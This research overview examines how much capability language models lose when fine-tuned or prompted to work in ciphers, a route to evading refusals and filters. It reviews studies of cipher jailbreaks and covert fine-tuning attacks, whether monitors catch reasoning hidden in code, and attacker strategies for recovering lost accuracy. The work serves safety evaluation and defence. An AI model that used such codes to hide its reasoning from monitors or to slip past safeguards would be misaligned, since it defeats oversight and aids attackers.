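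Astra also depends less on written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra has a 50% chance of solving competition maths problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. If the improvement is real, a model like Astra could answer many encoded questions without written reasoning and lose little accuracy.

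Harder problems still seem to require reasoning that a monitor can spot. OpenAI asked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to secretly solve maths problems while they worked on a programming task, and chose problems that Astra needed a chain of thought to solve. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always failed some problems that it could normally solve. Astra solved those, but a monitor that could see everything Astra wrote and did caught it every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. However, OpenAI only prompted the models, so the test doesn't show what a model could do after training in a steganographic code.

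### Writing: small errors in a long answer

When the model has an answer, it still has to put it into code without making mistakes. If it gets each character wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n characters contains no errors is

P(no errors) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose e is 0.1%, an invented rate that means one error per 1,000 characters on average. A 500-character answer, roughly a short paragraph, would then have no errors about 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰). A 2,000-character answer, about a page, would have no errors about 14% of the time. A model can therefore copy very accurately and still rarely produce a perfect page.

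In the benchmark by Maskey and colleagues, models turned code into English and were less likely to recover longer texts perfectly. The share of texts recovered perfectly fell by 10 percentage points for GPT-4o, 19 for GPT-4o mini and only 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the length rose from at most 100 characters to about 300. Scores that give credit for nearly correct text barely changed for these models. Models may make different mistakes when they write in code instead of reading it.

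Real errors also tend to bunch together. Maskey and colleagues measured how closely each recovered text matched the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without worked examples, GPT-4o averaged 0.88 on the Caesar texts. If every character had had a 12% chance of error, GPT-4o would almost never have recovered even a 100-character text perfectly. It recovered 66% of the texts perfectly, so the others must have averaged only about 0.65. When errors bunch, more answers are free of errors than the formula predicts, but the rest contain more errors.

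A few wrong characters usually do little harm to ordinary prose. If a model encoding "good morning" writes "hpqe" instead of "hppe", the shifted form of "good", the recipient decodes "gopd morning" and understands it. A wrong digit in a phone number is much more serious, because the recipient can't work out the correct digit from the rest of the message.

Similarity scores can hide this difference. GPT-4o mini turned advice for patients with hypertension into "patience with your expectations should monitor your blood pressure regularly". The result kept the advice and still scored 0.95, even though it no longer mentioned hypertension.

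The effect of a mistake also depends on the code. A wrong letter in a Caesar cipher damages one letter of the message. In a code made of five-symbol groups, one missing symbol shifts every group after it and may turn the rest of the message into nonsense.

Steganographic codes make different demands on the writer. Most of the text is only there to hide the message, so even a short message takes up a lot of space. In the sisters' note about shopping, a three-word message took 14 words. The tokens are all familiar, but the model has to put the right words in the right places while writing something that makes sense on the surface. The experiments by Maskey and colleagues and Fang and colleagues used only ciphers and other encodings that visibly scramble the text, so they provide little evidence about this difficulty.

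### An analogy from rare programming languages

Small errors do much more damage in a computer program than in prose, since a single wrong character can stop the program from running. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on the same 80 programming problems in well-known languages and in five very obscure ones. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, the highest score was 11.2%, and no model solved anything beyond the easiest quarter of the problems. The paper's conference abstract compares scores of 0–11% with the 85–95% that leading models get on standard coding tests, which is less informative than the comparison on identical problems because those tests contain different ones.

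GitHub, a code-sharing website, has at least 340 times as many projects labelled Python as projects labelled with any one of the five languages, so the models had little chance to learn these languages in training. The prompt included each language's documentation, but this didn't make up for the lack of training, and adding three solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points.

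In the three rarest languages, 70% to 100% of the programs written by GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, failed before they started running, usually because they broke the language's rules. In the other two, GPT-5.4 more often wrote a valid program that gave the wrong result. A model working in a cipher might similarly produce gibberish at first and later produce readable text with mistakes in it.

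Programming in these languages differs from writing in a cipher in several ways, most of which make the programming results look worse than a cipher's would. The inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, so a programmer has to build even simple operations from tiny steps. A letter cipher changes how English looks but keeps its words and grammar. The scoring was also stricter than real life, since a program earned credit only if it gave exactly the right output in six tests, while an email with two typos is still usable.

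None of the models was fine-tuned on the obscure languages. Sharma and Chopra contrast their results with earlier work by Wang and colleagues on languages derived from Python, where examples in the prompt raised accuracy in one language from 16.7% to 30.8%. A simple cipher is similarly close to English, so it should be easier to learn than Brainfuck.

### Forgetting, and what practice might change

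Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it could do before, whether or not the training data is encoded, because it changes weights that other skills depend on. Researchers call this forgetting. It should affect plaintext as well as encoded text, whereas unfamiliar symbols, token inflation and copying errors affect only encoded text. The fine-tuned model's plaintext score therefore helps to distinguish forgetting from the other causes.

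A tuned model that has stopped reasoning before it answers will also do worse in plaintext, though it may have forgotten nothing. If its score recovers when researchers get it to reason again, it still had the knowledge. Researchers can also compare it with a model trained for the same amount on plaintext versions of the same harmless examples, to see how much damage the training would have done without the code.

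Practice should reduce some of the other losses, but not all. A model that trains on a cipher will become more familiar with it and may learn to use it without translating. But fine-tuning doesn't normally change the tokenizer, so a text that takes 2.5 times as many tokens in the cipher will still take that many afterwards. If a tuned model scores nearly as well in the cipher as in plaintext, token inflation can't be lowering its score much on that test. A large gap is harder to interpret, because it could come from token inflation, too little practice or difficulty reasoning in the cipher.

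These explanations remain largely untested in models fine-tuned on a code. Fang and colleagues looked for decoding inside a model that had only seen the code in its prompt, and a tuned model might work differently. The studies of restricted reasoning did not compare a tuned model's accuracy when it reasons in code, in plaintext and not at all. Maskey and colleagues measured how well models turn code into English, but not how often a tuned model makes mistakes when turning English into code. Multiple-choice tests can't measure those mistakes either, because they require so little writing that any loss on them must come almost entirely from reading, reasoning or forgetting.

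## Measured losses, from small open models to frontier systems

Few researchers have fine-tuned a model on a code and then published its scores when using that code. Many more figures, including nearly all those for recent models, come from models that were given a code in the prompt without fine-tuning.

### Models fine-tuned on a code

After Halawi and colleagues taught GPT-4 a cipher, it scored 80.5% on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, with all questions and answer options written in the cipher. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller OpenAI model given the same training, scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The 80.5% appears to have been measured before the harmful training, which then lowered the score slightly.

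The paper gives GPT-4's plaintext score only in a chart, so the upper limit on its loss assumes a perfect plaintext score. At that stage, training and the cipher together lowered GPT-4's score by at most 19.5 percentage points, or 26% after correcting for lucky guesses. The tuned model's score in the cipher was higher than the plaintext score of Llama 2 70B, a leading open-weight model of the time. It was close to the plaintext score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's previous model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, lost almost all of its capability.

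Such a wide gap after the same training suggests a threshold below which a model can't use the cipher at all. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* provides some support for this. The researchers tried to reproduce GPT-4's ARC-Challenge result with Llama 3.1 models and failed with the small ones. The 8-billion-parameter model reasoned too poorly in the cipher to be of much use to an attacker. Models that did better in plaintext kept much more of their ability in the cipher, so the gap between plaintext and cipher performance narrowed as model size increased. The researchers say it is still unclear whether this holds for stronger models and harder tasks.

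Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which the researchers used for their main experiments, could not learn every code. It failed to produce harmful answers in the simplified version of RSA or in an autokey cipher, and they dropped both from the benchmark. In an autokey cipher, the message supplies part of the key, so the same letter can be encoded differently at different points in the text. The codes the model did learn either give each letter one fixed substitute or put each word of the message in a fixed place in the text. Such rules are probably much easier to learn from examples. The capability loss therefore depends on the code as well as the model, and it is total for a code the model can't learn.

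*Trojan-Speak*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports a loss of less than 5% on reasoning tests for fine-tuned models with at least 14 billion parameters, compared with more than 25% in earlier work. The earlier figure probably doesn't refer to GPT-4's score of 80.5% on ARC-Challenge, which would be a relative loss of only 19.5% even if GPT-4 had scored 100% in plaintext. The comparison may therefore involve different models or harder tests, so it doesn't show that a better method cut the loss on one test from 25% to 5%.

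The 5% figure still matters. The Llama model that failed in 2025 had 8 billion parameters, but models less than twice that size now appear to lose very little. The extra parameters may not be the reason, since the codes and the training also differed. Even so, a provider can't use a threshold based on one code and one training method to determine which of its models are too small to be at risk.

| Fine-tuned model | Test | Plaintext baseline | Score in code | Loss |
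|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, cipher | ARC-Challenge | Chart only | 80.5% | At most 19.5 points |
| GPT-4, steganographic code | ARC-Challenge | Chart only | 84.3% | At most 15.7 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, cipher | ARC-Challenge | Chart only | Close to 25% | Nearly all |
| Llama 3.1, several sizes, cipher | ARC-Challenge | Chart only | Chart only | Smaller for larger models |
| Models with at least 14 billion parameters | Reasoning tests | Not in abstract | Not in abstract | Under 5% |

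The baselines missing from the table matter most for GPT-4 and Llama. Without them, a reader can tell whether the loss was moderate or nearly total, but can't distinguish a 10% loss from a 15% loss.

### Frontier models given a code in the prompt

A model given a code in a prompt has had little or no practice with it, so it should lose more capability than a model fine-tuned on the same code, unless the fine-tuning itself does a lot of damage.

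*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, under two jailbreaks. Both broke up the request and disguised the answer. The paper doesn't call them ciphers, but like ciphers, they make the model reconstruct a question and reply in an unusual form. Claude could reason before answering, and it scored 74.2% without a jailbreak, 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other.

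The lower score is close to chance, since random answers to 198 four-option questions would usually score between about 19% and 31%. After correcting for chance, Claude's score fell by about 85% under the more damaging jailbreak and about 51% under the other. Cunningham and colleagues highlighted this difference because it suggested that someone could find a jailbreak that did less damage.

Zhu and colleagues ran a much broader test in May 2026. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest model line, and Opus was its largest at the time. In the standard set-up, Opus 4.6 scored well below its published results, so the team also tested it with its thinking mode at maximum effort.

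All the questions were multiple-choice, and most were about biology. The five tests were GPQA Diamond, the biology part of WMDP, text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and two sets from LAB-Bench. Of the LAB-Bench sets, ProtocolQA covers laboratory procedures, and CloningScenarios covers multi-step plans for copying and joining pieces of DNA. Averaged over all five tests and all the jailbreaks, the relative loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking.

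The next table compares the two studies on GPQA Diamond, the one test they share. The losses follow from the published scores.

| Model | Jailbreaks | Baseline | Score with jailbreak | Loss in points | Relative loss | Relative loss after correcting for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | One | 74.2% | 32.3% | 41.9 | 56% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Another | 74.2% | 49% | 25.2 | 34% | 51% |
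| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Average of 28 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 25.5 | 39% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Average of 28 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 18.8 | 27% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average of 28 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 17.6 | 24% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Average of 28 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 14.8 | 18% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 28 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 15.0 | 17% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Average of 28 | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.1 | 6% | 8% |

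Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had the same baseline, yet Opus 4 lost far more under one of its two jailbreaks than Sonnet 4.5 lost on average. The difference probably comes more from the jailbreaks than from the models. Cunningham and colleagues chose examples of attacks that had beaten an earlier version of Anthropic's filters, while Zhu and colleagues included many simple ones. Zhu's team also kept the best of ten scores, which raised their results.

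A jailbroken model typically scored about as well as an ordinary model one or two steps below it in the range. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking did better, with an average jailbroken score higher than Sonnet 4.5's normal score on all five tests.

### Codes a model can read and codes it can't

Nine of the 28 jailbreaks in these averages used techniques other than ciphers, such as role play, so the averages don't isolate the loss from working in code. The stronger models generally lost less than 10% with these nine, though one of them caused a loss of 10% to 14%. If the nine caused no loss for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the 19 cipher jailbreaks would account for the whole loss, and their average would be 7.7% × 28/19, or about 11%. If the ciphers did at least as much damage as the other jailbreaks, their average loss for this model was between about 8% and 11%.

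Losses varied so much between codes that even an average for ciphers alone would describe few of them. For each model, Zhu and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks from least to most damaging. The losses stayed low for part of the list and then climbed steeply, with the climb starting later for stronger models. The stronger models lost almost no capability with widely known encodings such as Morse code, but Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 lost roughly a third of theirs with complex ciphers. A few codes remained difficult for every model.

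The team looked for the reason in the transcripts of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on GPQA Diamond. Success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Much of Haiku 4.5's loss therefore came from questions it couldn't decode, where its knowledge of biology made no difference.

This pattern resembles the threshold in the fine-tuned models. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed in a cipher that GPT-4 could use. But fine-tuning can teach a model to read a code that it couldn't work out from a prompt, so a tuned model may lose less than a third of its capability on complex ciphers. If tuning removed every decoding failure, the remaining loss would come from reasoning and writing in the code.

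The prompted tests may understate that remaining loss. One of the ten ways of asking told the model to decode the question before answering, and a model that writes out the decoded question is no longer working entirely in code. This approach most often worked best for Opus 4.5 and for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. Haiku 4.5 most often did best when it answered directly, perhaps because its attempts at decoding failed. Opus 4.6 may also have done much of its thinking in plain English, since Zhu and colleagues describe checking whether the model stayed in code, but only for a separate set of longer tasks.

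Reasoning in a cipher is probably harder than reading one. Zhu's team cites *All Code, No Thought*, a 2025 paper by Guo, Sleight and Roger, which found that models struggled to reason in a cipher even when they could translate it accurately. A loss of 8% to 11% is therefore a reasonable estimate for a very strong model that has to read a cipher it hasn't practised and can decode it openly, but not for a model that has to do everything in the cipher.

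### Long codes, hard questions and long tasks

The jailbreaks that added the most text to a question tended to cause the largest losses. On GPQA Diamond, the median jailbreak added 2,226 tokens and the longest added more than 38,000. Zhu and colleagues ranked the jailbreaks by added tokens and by loss, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.69 across all five tests and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond. It was 0.59 among the ciphers alone, so the overall result didn't arise only because ciphers are longer than other jailbreaks.

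Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the loss came from how unusual the text was. They measured each prompt's perplexity, which is high when a model predicts the next token poorly. Perplexity didn't correlate significantly with the loss, with or without controlling for length. They concluded that the burden of decoding comes from the amount of text, not its novelty.

This seems to conflict with Maskey and colleagues' finding that ciphers of equal length could differ greatly in difficulty, apparently because some were more common in the models' training data. But perplexity is a poor measure of whether a model has learned a code. If a cipher replaces each letter with several symbols that always occur together, most of the symbols are easy to predict, even for a model that cannot decode them. Some of the longest codes in the tests were repetitive in this way.

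Morse code is further evidence that length isn't the only explanation. It took almost seven times as many tokens as plaintext in Maskey and colleagues' tests, yet Zhu's stronger models handled it with hardly any loss. Longer jailbreaks also tend to combine more tricks and instructions, so token count partly measures a jailbreak's complexity. Length and familiarity probably both matter, but these experiments can't cleanly separate their effects.

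Models lost more capability on tests that need more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each test needs by subtracting a model's score when it answers immediately from its best score with reasoning, both measured without a jailbreak. The gap was about 1 point for WMDP, 7 for both ProtocolQA and VCT, 17 for CloningScenarios and 25 for GPQA Diamond. The relative loss, averaged over all the models, was 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

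For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, ranking the tests by reasoning gap gave nearly the same order as ranking them by loss, with a correlation of 0.90. For Haiku 4.5 the correlation was only 0.30, and it lost about 30% or more on every test. This fits the evidence from the transcripts, because a model that can't read the question fails whether or not the question needs reasoning. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern only suggestive, because five tests are very few for a correlation and the tests differ in subject and length.

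Losses were even larger on longer tasks. On Zhu and colleagues' open-ended biology tasks, jailbreaks reduced the score of the non-refusing Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%, from 58.6% to about 35%. Individual losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, and the largest came from a jailbreak that used no cipher. The loss in Morse code was 60.7%, although the stronger models had answered single questions in Morse with little difficulty, so being able to read a code is evidently not enough to do longer tasks in it.

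These figures are rough because the team used only 30 tasks for each jailbreak and the model stayed in code for only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. The loss might have been larger if the model had never slipped into plaintext, or smaller if it had practised the code beforehand.

### Whether stronger models lose less

The next table gives the average relative loss for each model on each of Zhu and colleagues' tests, calculated from their published scores.

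| Model | GPQA Diamond | WMDP | VCT | ProtocolQA | CloningScenarios | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 33% | 32% | 30% | 31% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 27% | 14% | 34% | 18% | 30% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 24% | 10% | 21% | 11% | 27% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 18% | 7% | 11% | 6% | 17% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17% | 6% | 12% | 4% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 6% | 2% | 6% | 0% | 25% | 7.7% |

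The average loss falls at every step. On GPQA Diamond, the loss corrected for chance falls from 64% to 8%, so lucky guessing doesn't explain the trend. The stronger models lost no more than the weaker ones on nearly all 28 jailbreaks, so the trend doesn't depend on a few unusual ones either.

Part of the improvement comes from extra reasoning rather than a better model. On the table's first four tests, Opus 4.6 lost an average of 9.9% in the standard set-up and 3.5% with maximum thinking. The loss hardly changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in the standard set-up. A provider that tests a model with little or no thinking could therefore underestimate what it can do in encoded text.

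CloningScenarios is the exception. With maximum thinking, the loss on this test rose from 17% to 25% and accounts for well over half of the model's total loss across the five tests. The loss grew because thinking raised the score without a jailbreak from 75.8% to 97.0%, but raised the average score with a jailbreak only from 62.7% to 73.2%.

The questions in CloningScenarios are long, and a typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to each, about seven times as many as on GPQA Diamond. The test seems to have had only 33 questions, because every baseline score is a multiple of 1/33. Each question would then be worth about three points, so the 97.0% baseline could be off by a few points by chance, which is not enough to explain a gap of almost 24 points. A model may well lose the most on long problems it has only just become able to solve, even as its losses on easier ones shrink towards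 zero.

The results from fine-tuned models are similar. GPT-4 could use a cipher that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't, and larger Llama models kept more of their plaintext ability than smaller ones. However, Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax did not fall as Llama 3.1 models increased in size from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Differences in the attacks, models, questions, baselines or scoring could explain the conflicting results.

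The attacks are the most convincing explanation. A cipher preserves all the information in a question, so a model that is better at decoding can recover more of it. None of Nikolić and colleagues' eight jailbreaks was a cipher, and the largest capability losses came from those that repeatedly rewrote the prompt. If the rewriting hides the question in an elaborate story or changes its meaning, a larger model may be unable to recover the original question. Several of the other jailbreaks reduced capability only slightly even in smaller models, so larger models had almost no room to do better.

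Zhu and colleagues' results partly support this. The jailbreaks they tested without a cipher left the question intact, and the losses from these generally dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, then stayed fairly low and changed little. The losses from complex ciphers fell more gradually across the whole range of models. Among the stronger models, then, the trend comes mainly from ciphers. But the sharp drop after Haiku 4.5 shows that ability can matter for other jailbreaks too, so the absence of ciphers can't be the only reason Nikolić and colleagues saw no trend.

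The range of models may also matter. The Llama models date from 2024 and differ mainly in size, so that experiment tested the effect of size, which isn't the same as capability. The Claude models differ in size, training and age, and one also had more reasoning time. They also all come from one company. Zhu and colleagues expect the same trend in other companies' models but didn't test any.

The difference in test questions is a weaker explanation. Nikolić and colleagues used maths problems as well as biology, and maths needs several correct steps in a row. But both teams used WMDP, and on that test the loss for Claude models fell from 33% to 2%. If subject matter were decisive, the results on the shared test should have been more similar.

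The baselines also differed, because only Nikolić and colleagues had first made their models refuse the questions. If adding refusals had damaged the Llama models, even a perfect jailbreak would have shown a loss of capability. The best jailbreaks showed almost no loss, so any such damage must have been small.

The scoring method could matter more than any of these except the attacks. Nikolić and colleagues leave out questions the model fails to answer, while Zhu and colleagues count them as wrong. Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100 questions right in plaintext. In encoded text, the weaker model gives 60 readable answers, of which 45 are correct, and the stronger one gives 96, of which 72 are correct. For both, 75% of readable answers are correct, so the jailbreak tax is about 6% for each. Under Zhu and colleagues' formula, the weaker model loses 44% and the stronger one 10%.

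A trend of this kind would affect anyone who needs an answer to every question, but the jailbreak tax would not measure it. Haiku 4.5's decoding failures make it likely that this omission explains some of the difference between the two studies. Applying both formulas to the same answers would show how much of the difference it explains.

Fang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter one even when the substitutions were random, which left no code to learn. The larger model's advantage must have come at least partly from the words that remained in plain English. A better score on partly encoded text is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at reading the code. The ARC-Challenge questions that GPT-4 answered avoid this problem because they were fully encoded.

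There is good evidence, from both fine-tuned and prompted models, that stronger models lose less capability when they answer short questions in a code. There is much less evidence for long tasks, on which researchers have tested only one recent model. The fine-tuned results are also less detailed than the prompted ones. Training a series of recent models on the same code, then testing each in both code and plaintext, would show directly how the loss changes with ability.

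## Whether the loss of capability limits the harm

If a model answers badly in code, a covert fine-tuning attack may not be much of a danger. The argument for this view has four premises:

1. Working in a code makes a model's answers worse.
2. Worse answers are less use to someone who wants to do serious harm.
3. The attacker can't recover what the code has cost.
4. What remains is no better than a model that anyone can download.

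If all four are true, the attack adds little to the harm that people can already do. The comparison with free models matters most, because if a free model does just as well, the attack adds little even when the code causes no loss of capability. If no free model comes close, the loss of capability only makes the attack less dangerous than it would be in plaintext.

### Working in a code makes answers worse

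Nearly every measurement supports this, but the losses range from under 5% in *Trojan-Speak* to almost everything for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A provider can expect the fine-tuned model to lose some capability, but can't rely on the loss being large. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* found that the loss shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, a company that upgrades the model it lets customers fine-tune will also reduce how much capability an attacker loses. But the evidence for this trend comes from short questions, and jailbreaks still lower Claude Opus 4.6's score on long biology tasks by an average of 40%.

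### Worse answers are less use for serious harm

Some harmful requests need so little skill that a weakened model can fulfill them almost as well as the original model. Someone who wants a hundred abusive messages to send to an ex-partner doesn't need a model that reasons well, and a few misspelled words won't make the messages less frightening.

The loss of capability also hardly protects people from simple fraud. Suppose a scammer sends 10,000 texts and 50 people fall for them. If clumsier wording cuts that to 45, the scammer can make up the difference by sending about 1,100 more texts. If the attack adds little harm of this kind, the reason is that free models can write such messages too.

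Small losses in capability matter more on long expert tasks because they compound. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 20 right only 12% of the time.

However, people can often notice a mistake and try again. The last column of this table assumes that the attacker catches every failed step and repeats it once, with the same chance of success as before.

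| Chance of getting one step right | All 20 right, no second tries | All 20 right, one second try for each failed step |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% |

Retrying undoes most of the effect of compounding errors, so these errors limit harm mainly when they are hard to notice. A programmer knows immediately when a program won't run. A mistake in a laboratory may not show for days, and a beginner may never work out which step went wrong.

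### A laboratory trial with novices

Good answers don't guarantee success in a laboratory either. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical guidance. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

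The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to the models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The group with the models had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, but even that difference was not quite statistically significant.

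After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their excellent scores on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and questions about cloning. Zhu and colleagues used much the same tests to measure how much capability models lose when jailbroken. A high score on such a test evidently doesn't show how much a model will help a beginner.

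Some of the trial's findings may explain why. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. People who used them submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

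This is reassuring about the attack because, if a model at full strength barely helps a beginner, removing its refusals gives that beginner little, whether or not the code makes its answers worse. The trial also makes it hard to tell how much a lower test score would reduce real-world success. A 10% drop could make almost no difference to a beginner who was going to fail anyway, or a large difference if the extra mistakes are ones that a beginner can't spot.

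The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with the models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked.

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and the participants were beginners. A trained biologist would ask better questions and catch more of the errors. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

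### The attacker can't recover the loss

This is the weakest of the four premises. An attacker can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. If a model answers correctly in code 70% of the time and its errors are independent, at least three of five answers will be correct about 84% of the time.

The attacker also needs the code only for requests the model would refuse in plain English. In Halawi and colleagues' experiment, the tuned model still behaved normally in plain English, and much of the work in a harmful project is harmless in itself. A fraudster might need a website, a spreadsheet and a letter to a landlord, and a model will help with all of them without the code.

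Suppose only four of the 20 steps require the code, and the model gets each of those right 90% of the time and each of the others 99% of the time. Its chance of getting all 20 steps right is then 0.9⁴ × 0.99¹⁶, or about 56%, compared with 12% when every step requires the code.

Asking again doesn't help if the model misreads the same word every time. Splitting a project into harmless and harmful parts takes some understanding of the project, and someone has to judge which answers are right. A skilled attacker could therefore recover much more of the lost capability than a novice could, but would probably gain less from the model in the first place.

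Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of prompting and kept the best score, so their figures already include some of this recovery. That makes the figures more useful for judging danger than the result of a single attempt.

### What remains is no better than a free model

An attacker who wants a model that doesn't refuse can download an open-weight model and remove its safety training at home. The attacker doesn't need to encode the fine-tuning data, because nobody is checking it. Nikolić and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unencoded data caused almost no loss of capability, so the open-weight model should keep nearly all of its capability.

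Let C be the closed model's score in plaintext, O the open model's score on the same test, and L the share of its score that the closed model loses in code. The attack leaves the closed model with a score of C × (1 − L). It beats the open model only if

C × (1 − L) > O

which is the same as

L < 1 − O/C

The right-hand side is the break-even loss. With invented scores of 90 for the closed model and 70 for the free, open one, it is 1 − 70/90, or about 22%. A loss of 25% would leave the closed model with 67.5, slightly below the open model's score. A loss of 5% would leave it with 85.5, which is 15.5 points above. An attack using the same code can therefore be pointless or worthwhile, depending on how good the free models are.

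Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch took the leading open model on an index that combines many tests and looked for the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. If the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one, the lag would be six months. Epoch says this estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their most capable closed models.

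Later estimates of the lag for particular skills are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking ability in October 2026, and at about seven months for a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photos of flat-pack furniture.

The average gap on Epoch AI's general index was 8 points, but an index score isn't a percentage of correct answers, so the gap can't be used directly in the formula. Two Claude models provide a rough substitute. Opus 4.6 scores 155.3 on the index and Sonnet 4.5 scores 147.2, so Sonnet 4.5 trails by about as much as a typical leading open model.

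In Zhu and colleagues' standard set-up, Opus 4.6 scored 85.9% on GPQA Diamond and the free stand-in scored 74.2%. The break-even loss is therefore 1 − 74.2/85.9, or about 14%. Opus 4.6 lost an average of 17% across all the jailbreaks, so an attacker would have done slightly better with the free stand-in. But attackers can choose their method, and some of the codes lowered Opus 4.6's score by far less than 14%. Practice through fine-tuning might reduce the loss further. The calculation rests on one test and one pair of models, but it suggests that current losses can fall on either side of the break-even point.

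The closed model in the formula must also be one that customers can tune, and companies may not offer tuning on their newest models. GPT-4o, which OpenAI opened to fine-tuning in 2024, scores 129 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152. For a pair like that, the break-even loss on most tests would be below zero, so the attacker would be better off with the open-weight model even if training on encoded data caused no loss of capability. The attack therefore helps an attacker most when a company offers tuning on a model only a few months behind the frontier.

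An average across many tests can also hide a larger gap in the skill an attacker needs. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, compares models on hacking tasks of different lengths. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it only matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. One of these simulations has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

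CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

A closed model may therefore be most useful on long tasks. But jailbreaks also reduced Opus 4.6's performance most on long tasks, though Zhu and colleagues measured this in biology, not hacking. Finding out which effect is larger would require testing both kinds of model on the same long tasks, one in encoded text and the other in plaintext.

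Attackers also consider price and the risk of detection, not just test scores. At list prices, a long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines also avoids a provider who might notice and close the account. Many attackers would probably accept a slightly weaker model for these advantages, so the fine-tuning attack could be unattractive even when the fine-tuned model is still slightly more capable than the open one.

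### When the free models are dangerous too

A fine-tuning attack can add little to a risk that is already high. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A closed model that was no better than GLM-5.3 at coding after the fine-tuning attack would pass the break-even test, but it could still help someone break into a stranger's computer.

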